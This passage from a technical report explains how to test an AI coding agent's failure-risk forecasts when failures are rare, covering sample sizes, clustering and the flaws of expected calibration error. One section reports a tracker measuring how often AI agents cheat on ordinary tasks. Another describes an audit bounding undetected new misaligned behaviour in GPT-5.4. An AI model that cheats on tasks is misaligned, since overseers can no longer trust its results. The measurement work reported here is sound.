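The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With $p_0 = 1\%$ and $p_1 = 2\%$, the formula gives about 790 cases. Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact figure is higher, at around 850. With 850 cases, the company would expect 8 or 9 failures if the agent were right and 17 if the true risk were 2%. It would reject the forecast if it saw 14 or more failures.

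Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 8,000 cases, ten times as many, because the company has to wait for about the same number of failures. For any small risk, the number of failures that a correct forecast would imply depends almost entirely on the size of the error:

| True risk compared with stated risk | Failures the forecast should imply | Cases if the agent states 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.4 | 240 |
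| 2 times | 8 | 800 |
| 1.5 times | 29 | 2,800 |
| 1.2 times | 165 | 16,000 |
| Half | 20 | 2,000 |

The company would quickly detect an agent that grossly understates risk, but an error of 20% would take more than a year and a half to detect, even if the agent gave every change a 1% chance of failure. An agent that states twice the true risk is also harder to detect than one that states half of it, because there are fewer failures to count.

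These numbers apply to each forecast level that the company wants to check. For the agent that gives 4% to 2,000 changes a year and 0.25% to the other 8,000, the company would need about 190 changes, or five weeks, to detect a true risk of 8% at the upper level. It would need 3,200 changes, or nearly five months, to detect a true risk of 0.5% at the lower level. If an agent spread its forecasts evenly over ten levels, each level would get only 1,000 changes a year, so checking a level of 0.1% would take eight years.

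Checking many probability levels also produces false alarms. With ten tests at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated agent has a 40% chance of failing at least one. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the company can run each test at the 0.5% level, but telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate then takes about 1,400 cases instead of 800.

Collecting more cases won't fix the label errors described earlier. If engineers wrongly blame 0.5% of harmless changes, the company will reject a correct forecast of 0.1%, and more data will only make it more certain of the wrong answer.

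### Sample sizes from clinical prediction

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test an existing risk model on new patients, which they call external validation. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. An event is an occurrence of the outcome the model predicts, so it corresponds to an agent failure.

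Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread. To illustrate the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events, and they generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, for patients with a forecast between 0% and 5%, the estimated event rates ranged from about 0% to 30%.

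Their alternative is to choose how narrow the interval for each measure should be, calculate the sample size for each, and take the largest. For the covid model, an interval of width 0.22 for the observed-to-expected ratio requires 423 patients, of whom 182 would have the event. The calibration slope measures how fast the true risk rises with the forecast, on a log-odds scale. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means that the forecasts are too extreme. An interval of width 0.3 for the slope requires a larger sample, with 949 patients and 408 events.

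Discrimination takes far fewer failures to measure than calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. They needed 85 events to estimate the AUROC with an interval of width 0.1, and 531 to estimate the calibration slope with an interval of width 0.2.

Suppose that eight of the company's first ten incidents came from the fifth of changes that the agent rated riskiest. If the agent could not tell risky changes from safe ones, the chance of eight or more coming from that group would be about 1 in 13,000. Ten failures can therefore show that the agent sorts changes well by risk, but they still leave its average forecast uncertain by a factor of 1.9.

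The event counts from medicine do not carry over to rare failures. In the covid example, 43% of patients had the event, so the numerator in the variance formula was 0.57. At a base rate of 1%, the numerator is 0.99, so the company would need about 316 failures, rather than 182, for the same precision. Observing that many failures would take about 31,600 changes, which is more than three years of the company's changes.

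The company should also set its target in relative terms. Riley and colleagues justify the width of 0.22 by noting that it corresponds to an error of about 5 percentage points in a risk of 43%. If the company accepted a 5-point error at a base rate of 1%, it could meet its target with 60 changes and no failures, since the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%, but it would have learned almost nothing.

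The spread of the forecasts matters as much for agents as for medical models. The agent that predicts either 4% or 0.25% separates its changes widely, and by the standard formula it would need about 137 failures for a slope interval of width 0.3. Nobody can estimate a slope for the agent that always predicts 1%. In the simulations by Snell and colleagues with the most uniform forecasts, the interval was wider than 1 even with about 500 events. Their rarest event occurred in roughly 5% of cases, so a company with a base rate of 1% or less should run its own calculation instead of taking a number from their results.

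The company can directly apply a check that Riley and colleagues recommend. It can assume that each of its logged forecasts is exactly right and simulate a year of outcomes a few hundred times. The calibration plots from these simulations show how far off a perfectly calibrated agent can look by chance. If the plots vary too much to be useful, the company needs more data.

These formulas have an awkward feature, which is that the user has to enter the model's true performance before measuring it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, replace the fixed values with probability distributions based on earlier studies. The user can then ask for a 90% chance of reaching the target precision, which they call assurance, instead of reaching it only on average. For the covid model, this raises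 the requirement from 1,056 patients to 1,181, and from 425 to 522 for the observed-to-expected ratio alone. (The 1,056 differs from the earlier 949 because the inputs differ slightly.)

Assurance is more important when failures are rare, because the company can choose the number of changes but not the number of failures. At a base rate of exactly 1%, 1,000 changes will produce ten failures on average, but fewer than ten in almost half of all samples. The company needs about 1,420 changes to be 90% sure of at least ten failures. If the agent is new and its base rate might be 0.5%, the company should plan for 2,840.

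The Bayesian paper also calculates how much additional patients would improve the decision about whether to use the model. Going from 522 patients to 1,181 brought an expected gain in clinical benefit of only 8.8%, so the paper chooses 522. By the same reasoning, if the company only wants to know whether reviewing the agent's riskiest changes beats reviewing changes at random, it can decide long before it has measured the calibration precisely.

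### Failures that come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but changes to the same repository share code, tests and reviewers. If one of them breaks something, the others are more likely to as well. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. For clusters of $m$ cases each, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

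where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. Suppose the 10,000 changes come from 500 repositories with 20 changes each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the company has the equivalent of about 5,100 independent changes and 51 failures. The uncertainty factor for the observed-to-expected ratio grows from 1.2 to 1.3.

If the same changes came from 20 repositories with 500 changes each, the design effect would be about 26 and the effective sample size only 385. The company would have the equivalent of about four independent failures.

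At a base rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.05 between failures in the same repository means that after one change fails, any other change to that repository has a 6% chance of failing. The agent can reduce the problem by recognizing fragile repositories and giving their changes higher forecasts, because only the correlation that remains after subtracting the forecasts from the outcomes matters for the observed-to-expected ratio. Even a careful agent may miss shared causes such as a faulty test server, which can let through several bad changes in one week.

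Repeated tests of AI agents are an extreme case of clustering. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%.

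An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. More repetitions would distinguish between these cases and give a more precise rate for the 25 scenarios, but would reveal little about tasks outside them. In the second case, the agent has a weakness in one scenario out of 25, and even if the 25 are a random sample, the exact interval for the share of such scenarios runs from 0.1% to 20%. Estimating the rate in ordinary use therefore requires more scenarios.

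### Kinds of failure nobody has listed

So far the company has known which failure to count, but an agent might also fail in a way that nobody has seen before. It is useful to know how common such a failure could be without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues set out a calculation for this in a 2026 preregistration, a public plan they filed before looking at the outcomes. They hypothesized that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold".

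They assumed that their audit would find any new kind of behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them was above the threshold but appeared too seldom. Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each, so the threshold $\theta$ for a sample of $N$ is the rate that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} = 0.005$$

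For rare behavior, this holds when the expected number of occurrences is about 20. With about 700,000 samples, the threshold is a rate of one response in 35,000, or 0.0029%.

The rule of three would have given a threshold of about 0.0004% for the same sample. The audit's threshold is nearly seven times higher because it requires ten occurrences instead of one and the calculation covers ten possible kinds of behavior at once. The calculation's weak point is that it assumes ten occurrences are always enough for detection. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues describe the evidence for the audit's sensitivity as limited, since it comes from detecting one fairly common behavior in an earlier model.

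For the company's 10,000 changes, the same requirements give a threshold of 0.2%. A new kind of failure could cause close to 20 incidents a year, a fifth of the total, and the company still couldn't rely on finding it. If engineers review every incident and would recognize a new kind of failure the first time they saw it, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, or five incidents a year.

### Cases needed at different base rates

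The table gives the approximate number of cases needed at one forecast level, assuming the cases are independent and correctly labeled. If the cases are clustered, the company should multiply these numbers by the design effect. The rows where the true rate is above the stated rate use the 5% test and 80% power from the earlier calculation, and assume the stated forecast equals the base rate.

| Conclusion allowed | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
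|---|---|---|---|---|
| After no failures: the true rate is no higher than this base rate | 60 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| The true rate is about twice the stated one | 150 | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| The observed-to-expected ratio is known to within a factor of 1.9 (10 failures) | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| The observed-to-expected ratio is known to within a factor of 1.2 (100 failures) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
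| The true rate is about 1.2 times the stated one | 3,100 | 16,000 | 165,000 | 1.6 million |

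## Why expected calibration error misleads when failures are rare

Every measure of calibration is less reliable when there are few failures, but some are affected much more than others. Expected calibration error (ECE), the calibration measure machine learning papers report most often, is badly affected. At a base rate of 1% it has four defects, and none of the published fixes below removes more than two of them.

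### Sampling noise counts as miscalibration

Suppose the company scores 1,000 changes that each have a true risk of 1%. The agent is almost exactly right about all of them, with forecasts such as 0.998% or 1.003%, and an analyst sorts these forecasts into ten bins of 100. Each bin should contain one failure on average, but the actual number varies by chance:

| Failures in the bin | Chance | Gap between forecast and frequency |
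|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.02 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 0.03 or more |

The average gap, and therefore the agent's average ECE, is 0.0073, even though its forecasts are perfect. An agent that gives every change a 0% chance of failure has an average ECE of 0.0100, because its gap in each bin is the observed failure rate. The perfect forecaster's ECE is only about a quarter lower on average, but it is higher in about 12% of individual samples and practically the same in another 17%. The agent that always forecasts 0% has no gap in bins without failures, so it has the lower ECE whenever more than half of the bins have no failures.

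The bias comes from the absolute value in the formula for ECE. A calibrated agent's gaps average out to zero if they keep their signs, but ECE drops the signs before averaging. Consider a bin of $n$ changes with a true risk of $p$, where the expected number of failures is at most one. The observed frequency $\bar{y}$ can fall below $p$ only if nothing in the bin fails. That has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ and produces a gap of $p$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the average. The gaps on the other side must add the same amount, because the signed gaps average to zero. The result is

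$$\text{E}\,|\bar{y}-p| = 2p(1-p)^n \qquad \text{if } np \le 1$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this gives 0.0073. When a bin contains many failures, the frequency roughly follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the average gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this effect folding, because the absolute value folds the distribution of gaps around zero. It calls the average gap of a perfectly calibrated model the noise floor. For small risks, the noise floor divided by the base rate is about $0.8/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures in each bin. The table gives the average ECE of a perfect forecaster as a share of the base rate. An agent that always predicts 0% would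 get 100% in every cell.

| Base rate | Bins of 100 | Bins of 1,000 | Bins of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 1% | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 181% | 74% | 25% |

In the bottom left cell, the perfect forecaster does worse than the agent that always predicts 0%. At a base rate of 1%, the same happens with any bin size below 69, because more than half of bins that small will have no failures.

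The bias also makes it hard to compare scores from samples of different sizes. If the company uses ten equal bins, a perfect forecaster of 1% risks will have an average ECE of 0.0087 after one month and 0.0025 after a year. The forecaster would appear more than three times better calibrated, though only the amount of data had changed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues saw this effect in a dataset of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They used the integrated calibration index, which is similar to ECE but replaces the bins with a smooth curve. One well-calibrated model scored 13.0 per thousand on average in samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand in samples of 32,000. The noise floor for 500 patients was 12.0 per thousand, so nearly all of the 13.0 could have been noise.

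*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) likewise shows that the estimated ECE falls steeply at first and then more slowly as cases are added, and that the bias is larger when calibration is better. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between predicted and observed failure rates, which adds bias when noise changes the gap's sign. This happens often when an agent is nearly right, but rarely when it is badly wrong in one direction.

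Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. These classifiers state the probability of being right, so their forecasts cluster near 100%, much as failure forecasts cluster near 0%. Even with 5,000 cases, the usual ECE could be off by two percentage points for a perfectly calibrated model. In a separate simulation, with forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, detecting a true error of two points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. These thresholds don't carry over directly to failure forecasts, since outcomes are noisier at a risk of 50% than at 1%, but an error of two points would be twice the company's base rate.

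### Errors that cancel within a bin

The usual ECE calculation divides the range from 0% to 100% into ten or fifteen bins of equal width. With ten bins, every forecast below 10% falls into the lowest bin, which may hold nearly all the forecasts when the base rate is 1%.

Suppose the agent gives 5,000 changes a 0.1% chance of failure and another 5,000 a 1.9% chance, but the true rates are reversed, so 95 changes fail in the first group and 5 in the second. All the forecasts fall in the lowest bin, where the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 1%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the forecast for every change is off by 1.8 percentage points. If the engineers reviewed the 5,000 changes with the higher forecast, they would see 5 of the 100 that caused an incident, compared with an expected 50 if they chose 5,000 changes at random.

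Real classifiers can have the same problem. In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) trained five kinds of model on an abalone dataset in which the target class was rare. Most of the forecasts fell into a single bin, so ECE mostly compared the average forecast with the average outcome. ECE ranked a random forest first, but a statistical test of the individual forecasts rejected 34% of the random forest's, compared with 4% for a neural network that ECE had ranked third.

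Sampling noise pushes ECE up and cancellation pushes it down, so a reported value is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a bound for each effect. With $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ cases, the average error from noise is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

and the error from averaging within bins is at most $(1+L)/B$, where $L$ limits how quickly the true failure rate can change as the forecast changes. More bins increase the first bound and reduce the second. The number of bins that minimizes their sum grows with the cube root of $n$, and the minimum shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

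For the company's 10,000 changes and ten bins, the noise bound is 0.037, almost four times the base rate. This bound is a worst case that doesn't account for how rare failures are. The noise floor formula gives 0.0025 for ten equal-count bins at a 1% risk. Even by this lower estimate, the company would need about 63,000 changes, with 630 failures, to reduce the floor to a tenth of the base rate.

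### Large relative errors look small

If an agent gives every change a 0.2% chance of failure and 1% of them fail, it has understated the risk fivefold. At a company that makes 10,000 changes a year, it predicts 20 failures and there are 100. Its ECE is 0.008, the same as for an agent that predicts 49.2% when the true rate is 50%.

Matsubara and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. They trained a model on data where 1% of cases belonged to the target class, then tested it on data where 2% did, so its forecasts were far too low. Its ECE was 0.0139. A well-calibrated model, trained and tested on data where 50% of cases belonged to the target class, had an ECE of 0.0138. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the models were equally good.

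ECE can also penalize overstated risk more than understated risk, which matters more if missed failures do serious harm. An agent that understates every risk can't have an ECE above the base rate, because no forecast can go below 0%. An agent that overstates risk can exceed that limit. With a 1% base rate, an agent that gives every change a 3% chance of failure has an ECE of 0.020, twice that of the agent that always says 0%. Any rule that accepts an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration would therefore pass an agent that never warns of a failure.

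### The constant forecast

The agent that always predicts 1% is calibrated but useless for choosing what to review, yet noise gives it a slightly lower ECE, on average, than a calibrated agent that distinguishes levels of risk. In a year's data, the constant agent has an average ECE of 0.0008, because all its forecasts share one large bin. The perfectly calibrated agent that gives 4% to 2,000 changes and 0.25% to 8,000 has an average ECE of 0.0011 if each group gets its own bin. The difference is tiny, but it grows when an agent distinguishes more levels of risk.

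### Equal-count bins

The simplest fix is to use bins with equal numbers of forecasts. In the reversed example, this separates the 0.1% forecasts from the 1.9% forecasts and gives the correct error of 0.018. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins with every method they tried.

Cancellation can still occur in the top bin, where the forecasts are usually most spread out. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 changes include 900 with a forecast of 1% and 100 with a forecast of 20%, which add up to 29 expected failures. If 24 of the 900 and 5 of the 100 fail, the actual total is also 29, and the bin shows no gap. Yet the 20% forecasts, which engineers are most likely to act on, were four times too high.

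Equal-count bins don't fix the scale problem. In the simulation where the share of the target class doubled from 1% to 2%, they gave the same expected calibration error as equal-width bins, 0.0139. A bin with 1,000 changes also has only about ten failures on average, and the safer bins will have even fewer if the agent is skilled.

### Corrections for the bias

A common correction starts from squared gaps, because sampling noise adds its variance directly to the expected squared gap. Roelofs and colleagues trace it to work by Bröcker and by Ferro and Fricker in 2012. It subtracts an estimate of that variance in each bin:

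$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

For a perfect forecaster, the result averages zero. But in a bin without failures, the estimated variance is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing. The correction works on average only because it subtracts too much from other bins. In the example with 1,000 changes and ten failures, a perfect forecaster's corrected score has a standard deviation of about 0.00004. The agent that always predicts 0% averages 0.00010, with a standard deviation of about 0.00008. The correction removes the bias, but the scores remain noisy because there are so few failures.

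Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct the absolute error instead. Their most successful method shrinks all the observed gaps by a single factor, chosen so that once noise is added back, the average gap would match the observed average. On the heart attack data, it reduced the average score for 500 patients from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, which is closer to the 3.9 it gave for 32,000 patients but still well above it. The method assumes that the noise is roughly normal, which is a poor description of the noise in a bin with one expected failure.

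No estimate of the absolute calibration error can be completely free of bias. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that always gives the same forecast $f$. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, any estimate calculated from $n$ outcomes has an average over repeated samples that is a polynomial in $\theta$. The calibration error $|\theta-f|$ is not a polynomial, because it has a sharp corner at $\theta=f$.

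Their own estimator, V-ECE, accepts a bias but reverses its direction. It divides the data into five parts and trains a model on four of them to predict outcomes from the agent's forecasts. That model then judges only whether each forecast in the fifth part is too low ($s_i = 1$) or too high ($s_i = -1$). After each part has had its turn, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i(y_i-p_i)$$

If every judgement is right, this estimate equals the true calibration error on average, and wrong judgements lower it. The judgements don't use the outcomes being scored, so noise can't systematically inflate the estimate. Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated outcomes so the true error was known. Ordinary ECE was too high in 88% of trials with equal-width bins and 75% with equal-count bins, while V-ECE was too high in 27%. The median V-ECE estimate was 84%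 of the true value.

With ten failures among 1,000 changes, the model would have about eight failures to train on, and its estimates at particular levels of risk would be close to guesses. A low V-ECE could then mean that the agent is well calibrated or that there were too few failures to detect miscalibration. Missing real miscalibration is safer than a false alarm if the purpose is to accuse an agent of miscalibration, but more dangerous if the purpose is to certify it.

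### Monotone bins

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. Their "sweep" starts with one bin and adds more, always with equal counts, for as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. A sensible forecaster's higher forecasts should correspond to higher risks, so a fall is probably noise. They found this the least biased method for realistic miscalibrated classifiers, while the squared correction did better for perfectly calibrated ones. (CORP reliability diagrams, which the next section covers, rely on the same assumption about rising risk.)

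The assumption is harmful when it is false. For the agent that has its two groups the wrong way round, the frequency falls from 1.9% to 0.1% with two bins, so the sweep goes back to one bin and gives an ECE of about zero. Matsubara and colleagues combine a similar rule with limits on bin size, by default between a twentieth and a fifth of the data, which would be 500 to 2,000 changes for the company. The upper limit would stop the method from merging the two groups, but the method would then have to allow some falls in frequency.

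### Class-weighted ECE

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, object that the common class dominates both the ordinary ECE and the equal-count version. Their Imbalanced ECE gives sparse bins more influence. In place of the usual weight $n_b/N$, each of $M$ bins gets

$$(1-\gamma)\frac{n_b}{N} + \frac{\gamma}{M}$$

and they set $\gamma$ to 0.3 with ten equal-width bins. This can help when a fair number of forecasts are high. It backfires if all forecasts are below 10%. The lowest bin then has a weight of 0.73 instead of 1, and if empty bins count as zero, every agent's score improves by 27% for no reason.

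One high forecast creates the opposite problem, because its outcome can outweigh everything else the company has recorded. Suppose the agent gives one of 10,000 changes a 95% chance of failure. That change has a bin to itself, with a weight of about 0.03. If the change fails, it adds 0.0015 to the score. If it doesn't, it adds 0.029, nearly three times the ordinary ECE of the agent that always says 0%.

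### The repairs compared

The table shows each version's average score for four agents at a base rate of 1%, over repeated samples of 10,000 changes. The scores assume that identical forecasts always fall in the same bin. All columns use absolute gaps except the bias-corrected one, which gives the square root of the average corrected score.

| Agent | Equal-width | Equal-count | Equal-count, bias-corrected | Monotone sweep | Imbalanced ECE |
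|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| Sorts correctly, 4% or 0.25% | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| Sorts in reverse, 0.1% or 1.9% | 0.0008 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| Always 0.2% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Equal-count bins with a bias correction are the best of these options. They reveal the reversed agent's error and, on average, don't penalize the calibrated agents. But they still give the constant agent the same score as the one that sorts correctly, and a fivefold understatement of risk still registers as an error of less than one percentage point.

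Matsubara and colleagues address the problem of scale by replacing the gap between predicted and observed rates with the share of forecasts that a binomial test rejects. When the event's true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, their measure rose from 3% to 92%. But the measure also depends on the amount of data. The test will reject almost no forecasts if each bin has only two failures, and with thousands per bin it will reject forecasts whose errors are too small to matter.

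### When a report gives only an ECE

In a coding-agent study discussed later in this report, rescaling the forecasts reduced ECE to 0.01. How good that is depends first on the base rate. An error of 0.01 is small if half of all attempts fail, but if only 1% fail, an agent that always predicts a 0% chance of failure gets the same score.

The reader should next ask for the number of failures, the binning rule, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated agent would have had with the same forecasts. Whoever reports the ECE can find this last figure by running the simulation described earlier for calibration plots and calculating the ECE of each simulated set of outcomes. Lane describes a related method called consistency resampling, which resamples the forecasts as well as simulating the outcomes. In the example with 1,000 changes and ten bins, the simulated scores would average 0.0073 with a standard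 deviation of 0.0021. An ECE of 0.010 would be unremarkable, while 0.015 would be good evidence of miscalibration.

A table of the bins is more informative than the ECE itself if it gives the number of forecasts, the mean forecast and the number of failures in each bin. The reader can then calculate the ratio of observed to expected failures for each bin, which makes a fivefold understatement of the risk obvious. If nearly all the forecasts are in one bin, the evaluator should split it further, for example at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, as far as the number of failures allows.

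To judge whether the forecasts help in choosing what to review, the reader also needs the agent's Brier or log score and the same score for a constant forecast of the base rate. The full list of forecasts and outcomes is the best thing to request, because the reader can use it to calculate all of these figures, as well as measures that don't need fixed bins.

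## Measures and tests that work with few failures

Several measures hold up better than expected calibration error when failures are rare. It makes sense to apply them in order of how many failures they need, starting with the least demanding. Most of the examples use one agent, which gave only six different forecasts during the year:

| Forecast | Changes | Failures forecast | Failures observed | Observed rate |
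|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4,000 | 2 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.30% |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 36 | 4.5% |
| 4% | 200 | 8 | 17 | 8.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 100 | 1.0% |

### The observed-to-expected ratio

The six-forecast agent predicted 40 failures in total and 100 occurred, so its observed-to-expected ratio is 2.5. The exact binomial interval for 100 failures in 10,000 cases is about 81 to 122. Dividing both ends by 40 gives an interval of 2.0 to 3.0 for the ratio, so on average the agent stated half the true risk or less. The agent's ECE, with one bin for each forecast, is only 0.006.

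The ratio of observed to forecast failures is usable even when nothing has failed. If an agent's forecasts add up to 10 failures and none occur, the ratio is 0 and the upper end of its interval is 0.37, which is good evidence that the agent overstates risk.

The company can also calculate the ratio for groups that it chose in advance. For forecasts of 0.2% or less, 17 failures occurred when the agent had predicted 6, a ratio of 2.8 (interval 1.7 to 4.5). For higher forecasts, the ratio is 2.4 (interval 1.9 to 3.0). The agent seems to understate risk by a similar factor in both groups.

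### Recalibration intercept and slope

A ratio of 1 means only that the totals agree. Suppose a second agent gives 2,000 changes a 4.9% chance of failure and the other 8,000 a 0.025% chance, which adds up to 100 expected failures. Exactly 100 changes fail, 80 in the risky group and 20 in the safe one. The ratio is 1, but the agent's forecasts are too extreme, and the safe changes fail ten times as often as it predicted.

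Logistic recalibration detects this kind of error. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, and fits a straight line between the log-odds of the forecast $p$ and those of the estimated true risk $\pi$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a calibrated agent, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. The extreme agent's two forecasts are 5.3 apart on the log-odds scale, but the observed rates are only 2.8 apart, so its slope is 0.53. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too spread out, with low risks stated too low and high risks too high, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

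Evaluators usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. A positive intercept then means that the agent understated risk. For the six-forecast agent, the intercept is 0.94, which multiplies the odds of failure by 2.6. This is close to the ratio of 2.5 because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when risks are small. The two measures differ more for common events. In a test of a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, where 49% of the tumors were malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report a ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81, which more than doubles the odds. For rare failures, the intercept adds little to the ratio, and the slope is more useful.

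Estimating the calibration slope precisely takes more failures. The six-forecast agent's slope is 0.88, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.03. With 10 failures instead of 100, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.4, which would be consistent with forecasts that are much too extreme or too moderate. In simulations by Snell and colleagues, the interval's average width exceeded 0.5 in every scenario with around 50 events.

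A published example shows how unstable the slope can be with few failures and how easily people misread the intercept. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 pregnancies, 23 of them with diabetes. The slope was 0.56, with an interval of 0.11 to 1.09. The intercept was −1.83, and the paper concludes that the model underestimated risk, but a negative intercept indicates overestimation. The model's ECE of 0.341 also indicates overestimation, because the ECE of forecasts that are too low on average can't exceed twice the base rate, or about 0.29 here.

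The company can use the fitted line to correct the agent's future forecasts. This won't improve the agent's discrimination, because a line with a positive slope doesn't alter the ranking of the changes.

### The CORP reliability diagram

Logistic recalibration assumes that a straight line describes the agent's errors. The CORP reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced, assumes only that the true risk never falls as the forecast rises. It estimates the risk at each forecast with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighboring groups whenever the group with the higher forecasts has the lower failure rate.

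For the six-forecast agent, the algorithm starts with the observed rates in the table:

1. The rate falls from 0.30% to 0.10% between the second and third groups, so the algorithm merges them. Together they have 7 failures in 3,000 changes, or 0.23%.
2. This is below the first group's 0.25%, so the algorithm merges all three. They have 17 failures in 7,000 changes, or 0.24%.
3. The rates are now 0.24%, 1.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%. They rise throughout, so the algorithm stops.

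If every forecast is different, each change starts as its own group with a rate of 0% or 100%, and the merging works the same way.

The diagram plots these four rates against the original six forecasts. All six points lie above the diagonal, although the one at 0.2% is close to it. The flat stretch from 0.05% to 0.2% means the outcomes don't support the agent's distinctions among its safest changes. When failures are rare, both axes should be logarithmic, because otherwise most points will crowd into one corner.

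With CORP, the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that ordinary reliability diagrams of 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. In their simulations, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than fixed or equal-count bins in almost every setting. The exception was forecasts with almost no relation to the true risk, for which a few large bins did slightly better.

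CORP also avoids the problem that the monotone sweep had with the agent that gives 0.1% to risky changes and 1.9% to safe ones. The algorithm merges the two groups into one with a rate of 1%, but the diagram still plots that rate against each original forecast. The point at 0.1% is above the diagonal, the point at 1.9% is below it, and the line between them is flat.

Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a calibrated agent's curve could stray from it by chance. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true frequencies could plausibly be. The software computes the consistency band using the simulation described earlier for calibration plots. If the agent's 2% forecasts were right, 800 changes would produce between 10 and 23 failures about nine times in ten, so the 36 that occurred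 are far outside the band. For the 0.2% forecasts, anything from 0 to 4 failures would be consistent with calibration.

Their software runs these simulations for small samples but switches to large-sample formulas for consistency bands when there are more than 5,000 cases. The company's 10,000 changes would trigger the switch, even though 100 failures is not a large sample. The company should run the simulations anyway. The bands will also be too narrow if failures come in clusters, because they are calculated as if changes fail independently.

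### Cumulative differences

Another kind of plot needs neither bins nor an assumption that risk rises with the forecast. The evaluator sorts the $N$ changes from the lowest forecast to the highest and keeps a running total of observed minus forecast failures:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i)$$

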